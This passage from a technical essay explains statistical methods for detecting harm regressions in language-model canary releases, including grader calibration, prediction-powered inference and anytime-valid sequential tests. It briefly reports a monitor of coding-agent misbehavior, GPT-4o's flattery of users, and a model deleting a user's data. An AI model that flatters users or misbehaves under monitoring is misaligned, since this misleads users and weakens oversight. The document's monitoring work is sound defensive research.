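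Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the traffic changes if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly good or bad. A developer could then measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for every release. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this approach on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but its score was 12.7 points lower in Mistral Large's raw grades and 33 points lower after one shared correction was applied to both models. In mathematics, the grader's error rates for the two models looked similar enough to share, but the correction still turned a lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9. This seems a strong argument against reusing an old calibration for a new version.

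### Blind review and separate calibration

Measuring the grader separately on each version's conversations would address this, but it is impractical with random samples when the harm is rare. People would have to label about 1.3 million harmless conversations from each version to distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from 99.89%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

Reviewing the flags takes much less work. In the running example, the canary serves 10,000 conversations a day and the grader flags about 12 of them, so one person can read them all. The control group produces over 1,000 flags a day, so reviewers can read a random sample and scale up the result. If their judgments are right, the false flags drop out, and confirmed cases double when harm doubles. Reviewers should not know which version wrote each answer, because they may judge the new model more strictly if they expect it to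 be worse. The developer can mix the flags from both groups and remove version names and dates, although reviewers may still recognize a version by its style.

Reviewing flags can't reveal harmful conversations that the grader missed, but missed cases distort the comparison less than false flags do. Sensitivity would have to fall by half to hide a doubling of harm, whereas a change of 0.01 percentage points in specificity was enough to imitate one. Developers can estimate sensitivity from a collection of known bad cases. OpenAI ran its monitor repeatedly on 21 internal coding-agent transcripts that it had labeled as serious misbehavior, and the monitor rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. To test whether the monitor would recognize new types of misbehavior, OpenAI also removed the description of each type from its instructions. The monitor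 would then have rated less than half of the serious cases as serious, though it would have given 95% of them at least the next level down. Sensitivity measured on known types of harm therefore probably overstates sensitivity to new ones. The collection should also include answers from the new version, since its style may affect sensitivity too.

### Prediction-powered inference

For more common behaviors, there is a better way to combine a few human labels with many automatic grades. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader to correct for an unlucky sample. In the form that Fiedler gives,

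$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda \,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{labeled}}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the harm rate that people found in a small random sample, $f_{\text{labeled}}$ is the grader's flagged rate in the same sample, and $f_{\text{all}}$ is its flagged rate across all of that version's graded traffic. Suppose people label 1,000 conversations and find 40 harmful, or 4.0%. The grader flagged 5.5% of those conversations but 6.0% of the whole traffic, so the sample was probably a little milder than average. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 4.0 + (6.0 − 5.5) = 4.5%. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much to rely on the grader. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the value that gives the most precise estimate, and the value approaches zero when the grader is useless. A bad grader then wastes effort but does little damage.

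In Fiedler's biology test, this method, with separate labels for each model, was the only one that reliably ranked the better model first. It still put the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. The grader barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the better statistical method did not make up for that.

The savings also depend on how common the harm is. If a harm occurs in 4% of conversations and the grader has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the best choice of $\lambda$ makes 1,000 human labels worth about 2,600. For the harm in the running example, 1,000 labels would be worth only about 1,090, because most flags are false, so the grader adds little information. It then makes more sense to label nearly all the flagged conversations and a small random share of the rest, and weight the results to match the traffic. *Stratified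 Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that dividing the data into groups like this can narrow the confidence intervals considerably.

Most of these methods assume the analyst chooses what to label without looking at earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A team that uses earlier results to pick suspicious cases for labeling needs one of the newer versions that allow this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends the approach to continuous monitoring with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

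### What users' reactions add

Users' ratings, complaints and replies provide some evidence of harm, and can expose harm that isn't visible in the model's answer. In one case from *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, in wording that could have meant either single cells or whole rows. The model wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user later reported that all their data was gone.

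Sheahan had language models search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Responses in these conversations were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior. This is useful for finding problems that nobody has defined yet, but it wouldn't save much reading when looking for a rare harm. If the harm usually occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, twice that rate is still only 2 in 10,000.

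User reactions are a less reliable measure of harm, because many people never complain and some harms are pleasant. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI found that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Comparing complaints between the canary and control groups is still useful, because a sharp rise in the canary group is a reason to investigate. A lack of complaints is only weak evidence that the model isn't flattering users or telling them convincing falsehoods.

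### Which conversations a developer may read

Privacy rules limit both grading and human review. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and API traffic. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Software removed names and other identifying details before the analysis, and they published only aggregate figures.

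A canary comparison under these rules can still be fair if the developer applies the same filter to both groups, but it covers only the people who pass the filter. A regression that mainly affects business customers, or answers about uploaded documents, could go unnoticed. Removing personal details can also make a correct statement look invented, if the software deletes a name or date that the model's answer relied on. This may explain the false positives that OpenAI suspected in GPT-5.5. With users' consent, authorized staff can check for this by comparing the grades on a few conversations before and after the details are removed.

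## Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Harmful conversations turn up one at a time during a canary, and if the new version is dangerous on the first day, the team shouldn't have to wait two weeks to find out. But repeating a test designed for a single look is peeking, which raises the false positive rate, so early checks need a test that stays valid when repeated.

### Why peeking fails

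In the running example, the rule of raising an alarm when the canary has four or more harmful conversations in one day has a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If the team applies this rule every day and the new version is no worse than the old one, the probability of at least one false alarm is 13% after a week and 44% after 30 days.

Most teams test the running total instead. Successive looks then share most of their data, so the false-alarm rate still climbs, but more slowly. Even when two versions are identical, the observed difference between them fluctuates by chance. A team that uses an ordinary test and keeps checking until the difference looks significant will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually if it sets no limit on the number of looks. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount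 in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. They also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, used a simulation to measure how often repeated checking causes false alarms. They drew two streams of numbers from the same distribution, so any alarm would be false, and ran each test at the 5% level after every new pair, up to 5,000 pairs. In 100 repetitions, the Mann-Whitney test that Kayenta uses raised a false alarm 57 times, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, raised one 64 times. A sequential test on the same numbers raised none. They knew the problem from their work at Netflix, where developers reran Kayenta's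 tests during a canary to catch regressions sooner.

A hundred repetitions is a small number, but larger simulations gave similar results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. An ordinary 5% test, repeated as responses arrived, had raised a false alarm in about 35% of them by the 2,500th respondent, while an always-valid test stayed below 5%. Fewer checks inflate the false-alarm rate less, but Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, found that 20 checks still raised it from 2.5% to 14.8%.

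### A bet against the new version

One remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets on which group the next harmful conversation will come from. Suppose the canary and control groups are the same size. If the two versions are equally harmful, the next harmful conversation is equally likely to come from either group. If the canary's harm rate is twice the control's, it comes from the canary with probability 2/3.

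The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a ratio after each harmful conversation. The ratio is the probability that the conversation would come from its group if the harm has doubled, divided by that probability if nothing has changed. This is 4/3 (2/3 divided by 1/2) for a conversation in the canary group and 2/3 (1/3 divided by 1/2) for one in the control group. The score matches the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets a third of what they have, at even odds, that the next harmful conversation will come from the canary. The team raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

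Here is how the score might develop over eight harmful conversations:

| Event | Group | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 |
| 1 | Canary | 4/3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | Control | 2/3 | 0.89 |
| 3 | Canary | 4/3 | 1.19 |
| 4 | Canary | 4/3 | 1.58 |
| 5 | Control | 2/3 | 1.05 |
| 6 | Canary | 4/3 | 1.40 |
| 7 | Canary | 4/3 | 1.87 |
| 8 | Canary | 4/3 | 2.50 |

Six of the eight harmful conversations came from the canary. This split gives a score of 2.5, which is weak evidence, and a fair coin lands heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14% of the time. The earliest possible alarm comes after 11 harmful conversations, all from the canary. An alarm requires 25 from the canary if the control group has produced 10, and 39 if the control group has produced 20.

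To find out how long an alarm takes on average, it helps to work with the logarithm of the score, because multiplying scores means adding their logarithms. If the harm really has doubled, each event adds on average

$$g = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.0566.$$

The alarm goes off when the total reaches $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, which takes about $3.00/0.0566 \approx 53$ events. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend the same calculation for planning clinical trials. The true average here is about two events higher, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. The number of conversations needed to produce 53 harmful ones depends on how rare the harm is.

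### Why the alarm is set at 20

If the two versions are alike, the bet is fair. Half the time the score rises by a third, and half the time it falls by a third, so its expected value after the next event is exactly its current value:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 1.$$

Suppose 1,000 teams each test a harmless new version and stop if their score reaches 20. Because every bet is fair, the teams' scores should still add up to about 1,000 however long they play. If more than 50 teams reached 20, their scores alone would total more than 1,000, and no other team's score can go below zero to compensate. So on average, at most 50 teams, or 5%, can ever raise a false alarm.

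This result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If $E_t$ is the score after $t$ events and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the developer will accept, then when there is no regression

$$P\left(E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

An alarm threshold of 20 limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, and a threshold of 100 limits it to 1%. Ville's inequality limits the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, whereas an ordinary test limits it only at one chosen moment. The team can therefore check the results after every event, skip a weekend, or extend the canary because the results are unclear, without changing the threshold.

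The inequality applies to any score that starts at 1, never goes negative, and, when there is no regression, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when the team stops. Such a score is called an evidence process, or e-process. If the new version is safer than the old one, the score falls on average, and false alarms become even less likely.

The real false-alarm rate is usually somewhat below the limit. In the example it is between 3.75% and 5%, because the score can be anywhere from 20 to just under 26.7 when it triggers the alarm. A canary that ends after a few weeks also has less time to raise a false alarm than the inequality allows for. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how a team that commits to a maximum length can use a lower threshold. The team can still stop the canary early, but loses the guarantee if the canary runs longer than planned.

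People who prefer p-values can get an always-valid one by dividing 1 by the highest score so far. The highest score in the table above is 2.50, so the p-value is 0.40. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values of this kind to A/B testing so that experimenters could watch a familiar-looking dashboard continuously.

A team must not reset a disappointing score to 1 and start again on the same release. Each restart is a new test with its own chance of a false alarm, and ten of them could raise the overall chance to 40%.

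### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The score in the example is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Abraham Wald built his sequential probability ratio test on this ratio in the 1940s. According to Ramdas and colleagues, if the alternative hypothesis (here, an exact doubling) is true, no other fair bet makes the logarithm of the score grow faster on average.

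Wald's original test also has a lower limit, at which the analyst stops and accepts that there is no effect. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the bet is equivalent to Wald's test without that limit. Without the lower limit, a test of a harmless version might never end, but a developer needs to finish the canary at some point.

In the running example, the developer could set the lower limit at 1/20. If the harm has doubled, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever falling that low. The reason is easiest to see with an imaginary opponent who bets that the harm has not doubled. The opponent multiplies their own score by 3/4 for each canary event and by 3/2 for each control event, so it is always 1 divided by the original score. If the harm has doubled, Ville's inequality limits the opponent's chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%. If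 the versions are alike, the opponent takes about 51 events on average to reach 20 and rule out a doubling. This result rules out only a doubling or worse, and a 30% rise could still have gone unnoticed.

### When the size of the regression is unknown

A bet on a doubling can miss a smaller increase. The score grows in the long run only if more than 58.5% of harmful conversations come from the canary, which corresponds to a 41% rise in its harm rate. If the harm rate has risen by only 25%, the score tends to shrink toward zero, and the alarm may never sound.

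Sokolova and Sokolov found the same sensitivity when they simulated a trial in which a treatment raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. The best bet for that effect, 31% of the score each time, detected it in 72% of trials. Betting 10% detected it in 12% of trials because the score grew too slowly. Betting 50% detected it in 59% because the losses were too large. The false-alarm rate stayed below its limit in every case, so a poorly chosen bet reduces the test's power but does not invalidate it.

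With the mixture test, the team doesn't have to choose a single size. It divides its starting score among several bets, such as a quarter each on rises of 25%, 50%, 100% and 200%, and adds up the results. The total has an expected value of 1 if there is no regression, so the alarm threshold can stay at 20. If one of the four sizes is right, the alarm comes no later than when that bet reaches 80 times its stake, since a quarter of 80 is 20. The table gives the approximate average number of events before an alarm.

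| Rise in harm rate | Bet on a doubling | Bet on the true size | Mixture of four bets (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | May never alarm | 484 | 708 |
| 50% | 287 | 149 | 218 |
| 100% | 53 | 53 | 77 |
| 200% | 26 | 23 | 34 |

The mixture detects a regression more slowly than a bet on its exact size would, but nobody knows that size in advance. Analysts usually spread the stake over a continuous range of sizes instead of four. A team that wants to detect only regressions should spread it only over increases in harm. If it also bets on decreases, the score could reach 20 because the new version is better.

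The team can also adapt the bet as events arrive. It estimates the canary's share of harmful conversations from the events so far and bets as if that estimate were right. It must choose each bet before seeing the next event, since otherwise it could always win.

If the team uses the observed share as its estimate and the first harmful conversation comes from the canary, the estimate is 100% and the team would bet everything on the canary for the next one. A control event would then reduce the score to zero permanently. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate slightly. One way is to add an imaginary event to each group. After six canary events and two control events, the estimate is then 7/10 instead of 6/8, and the next multiplier is 1.4 for a canary event or 0.6 for a control event. The team can skip the bet when the estimate is below one half.

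For a language model canary, a mixture over plausible increases seems a better default than an adaptive bet. The team can write the mixture down before the release, and it reacts to a large regression from the first event, whereas an adaptive bet first has to be fitted to some events. If one size of increase matters far more than the rest, the team can reasonably put more of the stake on it.

### Confidence sequences

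An alarm indicates that there is probably a regression, but not how large it is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would estimate the size, but like an ordinary test, it is designed for a single planned look. It has a 95% chance of containing the true value at that look, but a developer who checks it every day will eventually see an interval that excludes the true value.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The statistician Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed the idea from Wald's work about two decades later, according to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To construct one, the analyst runs a separate bet against every possible value and discards each value whose bet reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded.

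For a coin toss, the result is a short formula. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the next harmful conversation comes from the canary, and suppose that $k$ of the first $n$ did. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a general method for counts. With two groups and a stake spread evenly over all values from 0 to 1, their 95% confidence sequence contains every $\theta$ for which

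$$\binom{n}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k} > \frac{1}{20(n+1)}.$$

The left side is the binomial probability of seeing $k$ canary events out of $n$. The interval excludes any $\theta$ that would make the observed count too unlikely, and the limit gets stricter as $n$ grows.

Suppose that 50 of the first 100 harmful conversations came from the canary. The confidence sequence is then 0.5 ± 0.155. An ordinary interval would be 0.5 ± 0.098, so the confidence sequence is about 1.6 times as wide. After 1,000 harmful conversations, again with half from the canary, it is about 1.8 times as wide (±0.056 against ±0.031).

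Dividing $\theta$ by $1-\theta$ gives the ratio of the new version's harm rate to the old one's. After 100 evenly divided events, this ratio is between 0.53 and 1.90 according to the confidence sequence, and between 0.67 and 1.49 according to the ordinary interval. The confidence sequence only just excludes a doubling, so it would be reasonable to continue the canary if the tolerance margin were a 50% increase. The developer can expand the release once the confidence sequence's upper bound is below the margin.

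A bet against an effect as large as the margin may rule it out sooner than a confidence sequence does. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a treatment that improved the response rate by only 3 percentage points, when doctors would care only about a gain of 10 points or more. The bet ruled out a 10-point gain in 53.5% of trials, compared with 14.2% for a confidence sequence. Part of the gap comes from the bet's looser error limit (10%).

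*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built confidence sequences into its commercial experimentation service and tested them on thousands of real experiments.

### Planning a few looks instead

Medical researchers faced the peeking problem long before software companies did. They usually solve it with a group sequential design, in which they plan the maximum sample size and divide the allowed false-alarm probability among a limited number of looks at the data.

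A spending function determines how much of the budget is available by each point in the test. One of the functions tested in Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* grows with the square of the share of data collected. With a 5% budget and four equally spaced looks, the team may spend 0.3% by the first look, 1.25% by the second, 2.8% by the third, and all 5% by the last. It then calculates a threshold for each look, taking into account that later looks include the earlier data. If it skips a look, it can save that share for later.

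Some popular rules leave very little of the budget for the early looks. Sokolova and Sokolov used an O'Brien-Fleming type rule with 20 looks, which required a difference of 9.6 standard errors at the first look, falling to 2.1 at the last, slightly above the 1.96 that a single test would need. This is sensible if the main goal is a reliable final answer, but it is a bad fit for a canary, where the earliest harmful conversations may be the most urgent. A developer can spend more of the budget early, though this reduces the power of the final look somewhat.

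If the plan holds, group sequential tests are more powerful than always-valid tests. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, with at most 200 patients per group, the group sequential rule detected the benefit in 86% of trials, compared with 72% for the bet. Spotify ran a similar comparison with 500 users per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The group sequential test had about 90% power with the spending function above, and the always-valid tests had 67% to 77%. Even the crude Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% equally among the looks, had 75% power with 14 looks, though its power fell to 40% with 500 looks.

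Group sequential tests lose some of their advantages when the sample size differs from the plan. When Spotify's simulated experiments ran past their planned size, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to between 7% and 8%. When the experiments ended with fewer users than planned, the rate stayed below 5% but power fell to about 82%, or 71% with a spending function that reserved more of the allowed false-alarm rate for the end. The calculations also become impractical beyond a few hundred looks. Always-valid tests need no planned size and can run after every event.

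*Simple Sequential A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) proposes a compromise. The team fixes a maximum number of events, $N$, and checks after each event whether the canary has had at least $2\sqrt{N}$ more than the control group. If the maximum is 64, a lead of 16 triggers the alarm. The table compares this test with an ordinary test and with the bet on a doubling. All three keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, and the last column gives the approximate number of events each needs for about 80% power to detect a doubling.

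| Test | When the team can check | Alarm | Events for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Once, after 58 events | At least 36 from the canary | 58 |
| Miller | After each event, up to 64 | Canary leads by 16 | 64 |
| Bet on a doubling | After each event, with no maximum | Score reaches 20 | 80 |

By the 58th event, the bet would have detected a doubling only about two-thirds of the time. But it can raise an alarm after 11 canary events in a row, whereas Miller's rule needs 16 and the ordinary test always requires all 58 events. The developer can also continue the bet for as long as they like.

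Spotify, which receives its data in daily batches, uses group sequential tests. It lists Optimizely, Uber, Netflix and Amplitude among the users of mixture tests. For harmful behavior, an always-valid test seems the safer default because developers often extend, pause or resize a canary at short notice. A group sequential test makes more sense if people review the flagged conversations once a day and the canary has a firm end date.

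A developer can run a group sequential test and a betting test on the same data. In 14% of Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials, only the group sequential test detected the effect, and in 0.2%, only the betting test did. If either test can stop the release, the two have to split the allowed false-alarm rate, for example 2.5% each. The betting test's alarm threshold would then be 40 instead of 20.

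### What can still cause a false alarm

Ville's inequality protects against repeated looks, but it assumes that the coin is fair when there is no regression. Several ordinary problems can make it unfair.

Dependence between conversations can cause false alarms. Suppose each affected user has three harmful conversations in a row, and the team counts them as three separate events. A user in the canary group then multiplies the score by $(4/3)^3$, or 2.37, and a user in the control group multiplies it by $(2/3)^3$, or 0.30. If the versions are alike, the average multiplier is 1.33 instead of 1, so the score tends to rise even without a regression. Four canary users in a row would set off the alarm, and the probability that the first four affected users all come from the canary is 1/16, which is already more than 5%.

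The simplest solution is to count only each user's first harmful conversation. Continuous checking is harder when each user's measurement keeps changing, such as their average number of harmful conversations per day so far. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* calls this the "peeking problem 2.0" and warns that it can substantially raise false alarms even with a standard sequential test. Its safer alternative is to measure every user over the same period, such as their first seven days, and include them only once that period ends. A seven-day period delays the first result by a week, which is a long time if the harm is serious. Counting first harmful conversations avoids this delay but ignores whether the new version harms the same people more often.

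The order of grading also matters. Suppose reviewers grade all of the canary's flagged conversations before any from the control group. The score passes 20 once they confirm 11 harmful ones, even if the control group's ungraded conversations contain just as many. The team should grade both groups at the same pace and add events in the order in which the conversations took place. It must also review the same share of flags in each group or adjust the multipliers for the difference.

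Even with correct grading, the order of events can decide whether a test raises an alarm, because the score only has to reach the threshold once. Sokolova and Sokolov reanalyzed a 1965 trial of ulcer surgery. In two of its comparisons, seven patients died in one group of 100 and one died in the other. The original patient order was unavailable, so they used a random one. The highest score was 45.8 in one comparison, above their threshold of 40, and only 15.3 in the other. The guarantee still holds, but the effect of order is a good reason to look at the score's whole history after an alarm. The harm rate observed at the time of the alarm also tends to exaggerate the regression, because a run of bad luck makes an alarm more likely. The confidence sequence remains valid and is a better guide to the regression's size.

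An important advantage of a randomized canary is that the developer knows the odds. With two equal groups and no regression, random assignment makes the probability one half. Other uses of the same method require estimating the odds. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors individual runs of an AI agent and raises an alarm when a run seems likely to fail. It estimates from past runs how a successful run's scores should behave. Because this estimate may be wrong, it sets the alarm threshold from the highest scores in a separate set of successful runs instead of relying on $1/\alpha$. The threshold is trustworthy only if new runs resemble the old ones.

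A biased grader can cause a false alarm even when assignment is random. If its specificity is 99.9% on the old version and 99.89% on the new one, as in the earlier example, about 52% of flags will come from the canary when the two versions are equally harmful. A test that bets on a doubling would probably never raise a false alarm from this bias, because its evidence grows in the long run only if the canary produces more than 58.5% of flags. A test that uses a mixture of bets, including some on very small increases, would almost certainly raise one eventually.

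Continuous checking also can't make up for measuring the wrong behavior, which was the problem with OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

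## Sequential tests for comparing two versions

The betting test above suits two groups of equal size and a harm that either happens in a conversation or doesn't. Many canaries don't meet these conditions. The new version may get only 1% of traffic, the metric may be a score or a waiting time, and some harms take weeks to appear. Statisticians, several of them at Netflix, have developed sequential tests for these cases. The tests differ mainly in the kind of change they can detect.

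### Testing a whole distribution

Netflix monitors play delay, the time between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. A new release could lengthen the longest delays without changing the average. Lindon and colleagues treat this as a serious regression, because an extra second hardly matters to someone with a fast connection but may drive away someone who already waits too long.

Behavior scores can hide a regression in the same way. Suppose a grader rates the harmfulness of each conversation from 0 to 10. The old version scores 1 every time, while the new one scores 0 in 90% of conversations and 10 in the rest. Both versions average 1, so comparing their means would show no difference.

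Lindon and colleagues compare distribution functions instead. A distribution function $F(x)$ gives the share of readings at or below $x$. If high readings are bad, the new version is no worse than the old one when

$$F_{\text{new}}(x) \ge F_{\text{old}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

For any cutoff, the new version's share of readings above it is then no larger than the old version's. Statisticians call this relationship stochastic ordering. It fails in the example at a cutoff of 1, because 10% of the new version's conversations score above 1 and none of the old version's do.

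With stochastic ordering, the developer doesn't have to decide how much worse a 10 is than a 5. If the ordering holds, the new version's expected loss is no higher than the old version's under any loss function that never falls as the reading rises. But sometimes neither version is better throughout the range. The new version in the example has more 10s and also more 0s. The test would eventually raise an alarm, and a person would have to judge whether the extra 0s made the extra 10s acceptable.

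To run the test, the developer draws a band around each group's observed distribution function. With $n$ readings in the group, the band extends above and below the curve by

$$\epsilon_n = 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+\ln n) + 0.8\ln(3224/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, both true curves stay inside their bands at every $x$ and at every moment. The test raises an alarm as soon as the canary's band lies entirely below the control's at any $x$. For groups of equal size, this happens when the canary's observed curve is more than $2\epsilon_n$ below the control's. The table shows this gap for a 5% false-alarm rate.

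| Readings per group | Gap needed for an alarm (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 |

Bands designed for a single look would be about half as wide.

The test can also stop when the versions are nearly the same. The developer chooses a tolerance margin $\tau$, the largest gap between the curves that would not matter, and can stop and accept the new version once the upper limit on the true gap falls below $\tau$. Because the bands keep narrowing, the test must eventually either raise an alarm or accept, so the canary has a maximum length. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the maximum is about 52,000 readings per group. A single-look test with the same margin would need about 14,000.

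Lindon and colleagues report two canaries of Netflix's apps, both with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one, a change to the app increased play delay, and the test raised an alarm after about 65 seconds. Even at 100 seconds, the size of the increase was still uncertain, between 11 and 255 milliseconds at the median and between 51 and 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile.

In the other canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. A video that fails to start has no play delay, so Netflix also logs every successful start. Lindon and colleagues applied the test to the gaps between successive starts, which lengthen when fewer videos start. The test raised an alarm after 11 seconds. They estimate that Netflix's earlier single-look tests would have taken 30 minutes or more to detect either problem. These times depend on Netflix's high traffic, and the event counts are confidential,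 so the times can't be converted into numbers of conversations.

The test assumes that readings are independent, so a chatbot developer should use one reading per user. When applied to gaps between events, it also assumes that the typical gap stays the same throughout the canary. This is reasonable over 11 seconds but not over a week, because usage varies with the time of day. The test also needs far too much data to be useful for rare harms. In the running example, the two harm rates differ by 0.01 percentage points, and each group would need about 3.5 billion conversations before the bands were likely to separate.

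### Counting rare events at any traffic split

Abraham Wald described comparing a standard gun with a modified one in gusty wind. If both guns fire at the same moment, each gust affects them equally, and the gun with more hits is probably better. Lindon and Malek use the same idea to compare counts of errors or signups when traffic rises and falls.

Let $s$ be the canary's share of traffic. At time $t$, harmful conversations would occur at a rate $\lambda(t)$ if everyone used the old version and $r\lambda(t)$ if everyone used the new one, so $r$ is 2 if the harm has doubled. The canary then produces harmful conversations at the rate $s r\lambda(t)$, and the control group produces them at the rate $(1-s)\lambda(t)$. The probability that the next one comes from the canary is its share of the total:

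$$\theta = \frac{s\,r\,\lambda(t)}{s\,r\,\lambda(t) + (1-s)\,\lambda(t)} = \frac{s\,r}{1 + s(r-1)}.$$

The volume $\lambda(t)$ cancels. A holiday or a news story that doubles harmful requests in both groups makes events arrive faster, but it doesn't change how likely the next one is to come from each group. If there is no regression, $r$ is 1 and $\theta$ equals $s$.

This extends the bet on a doubling to any split. The table shows how the multipliers change.

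| Canary's share of traffic | Chance that the next event is the canary's, no regression | Same chance if harm has doubled | Multiplier for a canary event | Multiplier for a control event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 20% | 33.3% | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.98% | 1.98 | 0.99 |

With a 1% canary, each canary event nearly doubles the score, and each control event lowers it by only about 1%.

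Lindon and Malek spread the stake over all possible values of $\theta$ instead of betting on one. After $n$ harmful conversations, $k$ of them from the canary, the score is

$$E_n = \frac{B(a+k,\; b+n-k)}{B(a,b)} \cdot \frac{1}{s^k(1-s)^{n-k}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard mathematical function, and $a$ and $b$ determine how the stake is spread. The alarm threshold is still $1/\alpha$.

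The score is easy to update by hand because each canary event multiplies it by $\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$ divided by $s$, where $k$ and $n$ are the counts before that event. With $a = b = 1$, this is the adaptive bet that adds one imaginary event to each group.

For a small canary, an even spread wastes most of the stake. Half of it goes on values of $\theta$ above 50%, and a 1% canary would reach 50% only if the new version were 99 times as harmful. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the stake around the value expected with no regression. The running example shows how much this matters. After ten days, the canary has produced about 20 harmful conversations and the control group about 990, which gives these scores:

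| Bet | Score after ten days |
|---|---|
| Even spread ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 0.5 |
| Concentrated near 1% ($a=1$, $b=99$) | 7 |
| Exact doubling | 45 |

All three bets keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, but only the bet on a doubling has passed 20. That bet had an advantage because it assumed the correct size of increase, but the difference is still a good reason to bet on plausible increases, as recommended earlier, instead of using default settings.

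Converting a confidence sequence for $\theta$ into one for the ratio of harm rates now has to account for the split:

$$r = \frac{\theta(1-s)}{(1-\theta)s}.$$

Lindon and Malek describe a canary at a large streaming company in which a bug affected about 60% of devices. The test detected the drop in successful video starts in less than a second. In another case, which is more instructive for slower metrics, the company was comparing two signup pages. Lindon and Malek first assumed that each page had a constant signup rate, but the successive intervals eventually had no value in common, which would rarely happen if the assumption were true. When they assumed only that the ratio between the two rates was constant, the intervals no longer conflicted. The test could have picked a winner after about one week instead of nine.

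The cancellation works only for changes that affect both groups equally. If the operator expands the canary from 1% to 5%, a bet on a fixed ratio remains valid as long as the test uses the canary's share $s$ at the time of each event. To compare harm rates per conversation, the developer should set $s$ to the canary's share of conversations. If the new version encourages people to hold more conversations, a canary with 1% of users may have 1.2% of conversations, and a test with $s$ set to 1% would tend to raise an alarm even if each conversation were no more likely to be harmful. A rise in harm per user may still be worth knowing about, but it is a different finding.

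The same formula can check for a sample ratio mismatch. Each newly assigned user counts as an event, and $s$ is the planned share. Teams usually run this check once, with a chi-squared test after the experiment ends. A sequential test can detect faulty assignment in time to fix it.

### Learning what to bet on

A developer may know that a behavior matters without knowing how it will change. For example, a new model's toxicity scores could rise slightly in every answer or sharply in a few. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to find the difference while the test is running.

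Both versions answer the same prompt, and a grader gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The network, $\phi$, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The test then multiplies its running score by

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(\text{old answer's score}) - \phi(\text{new answer's score})}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

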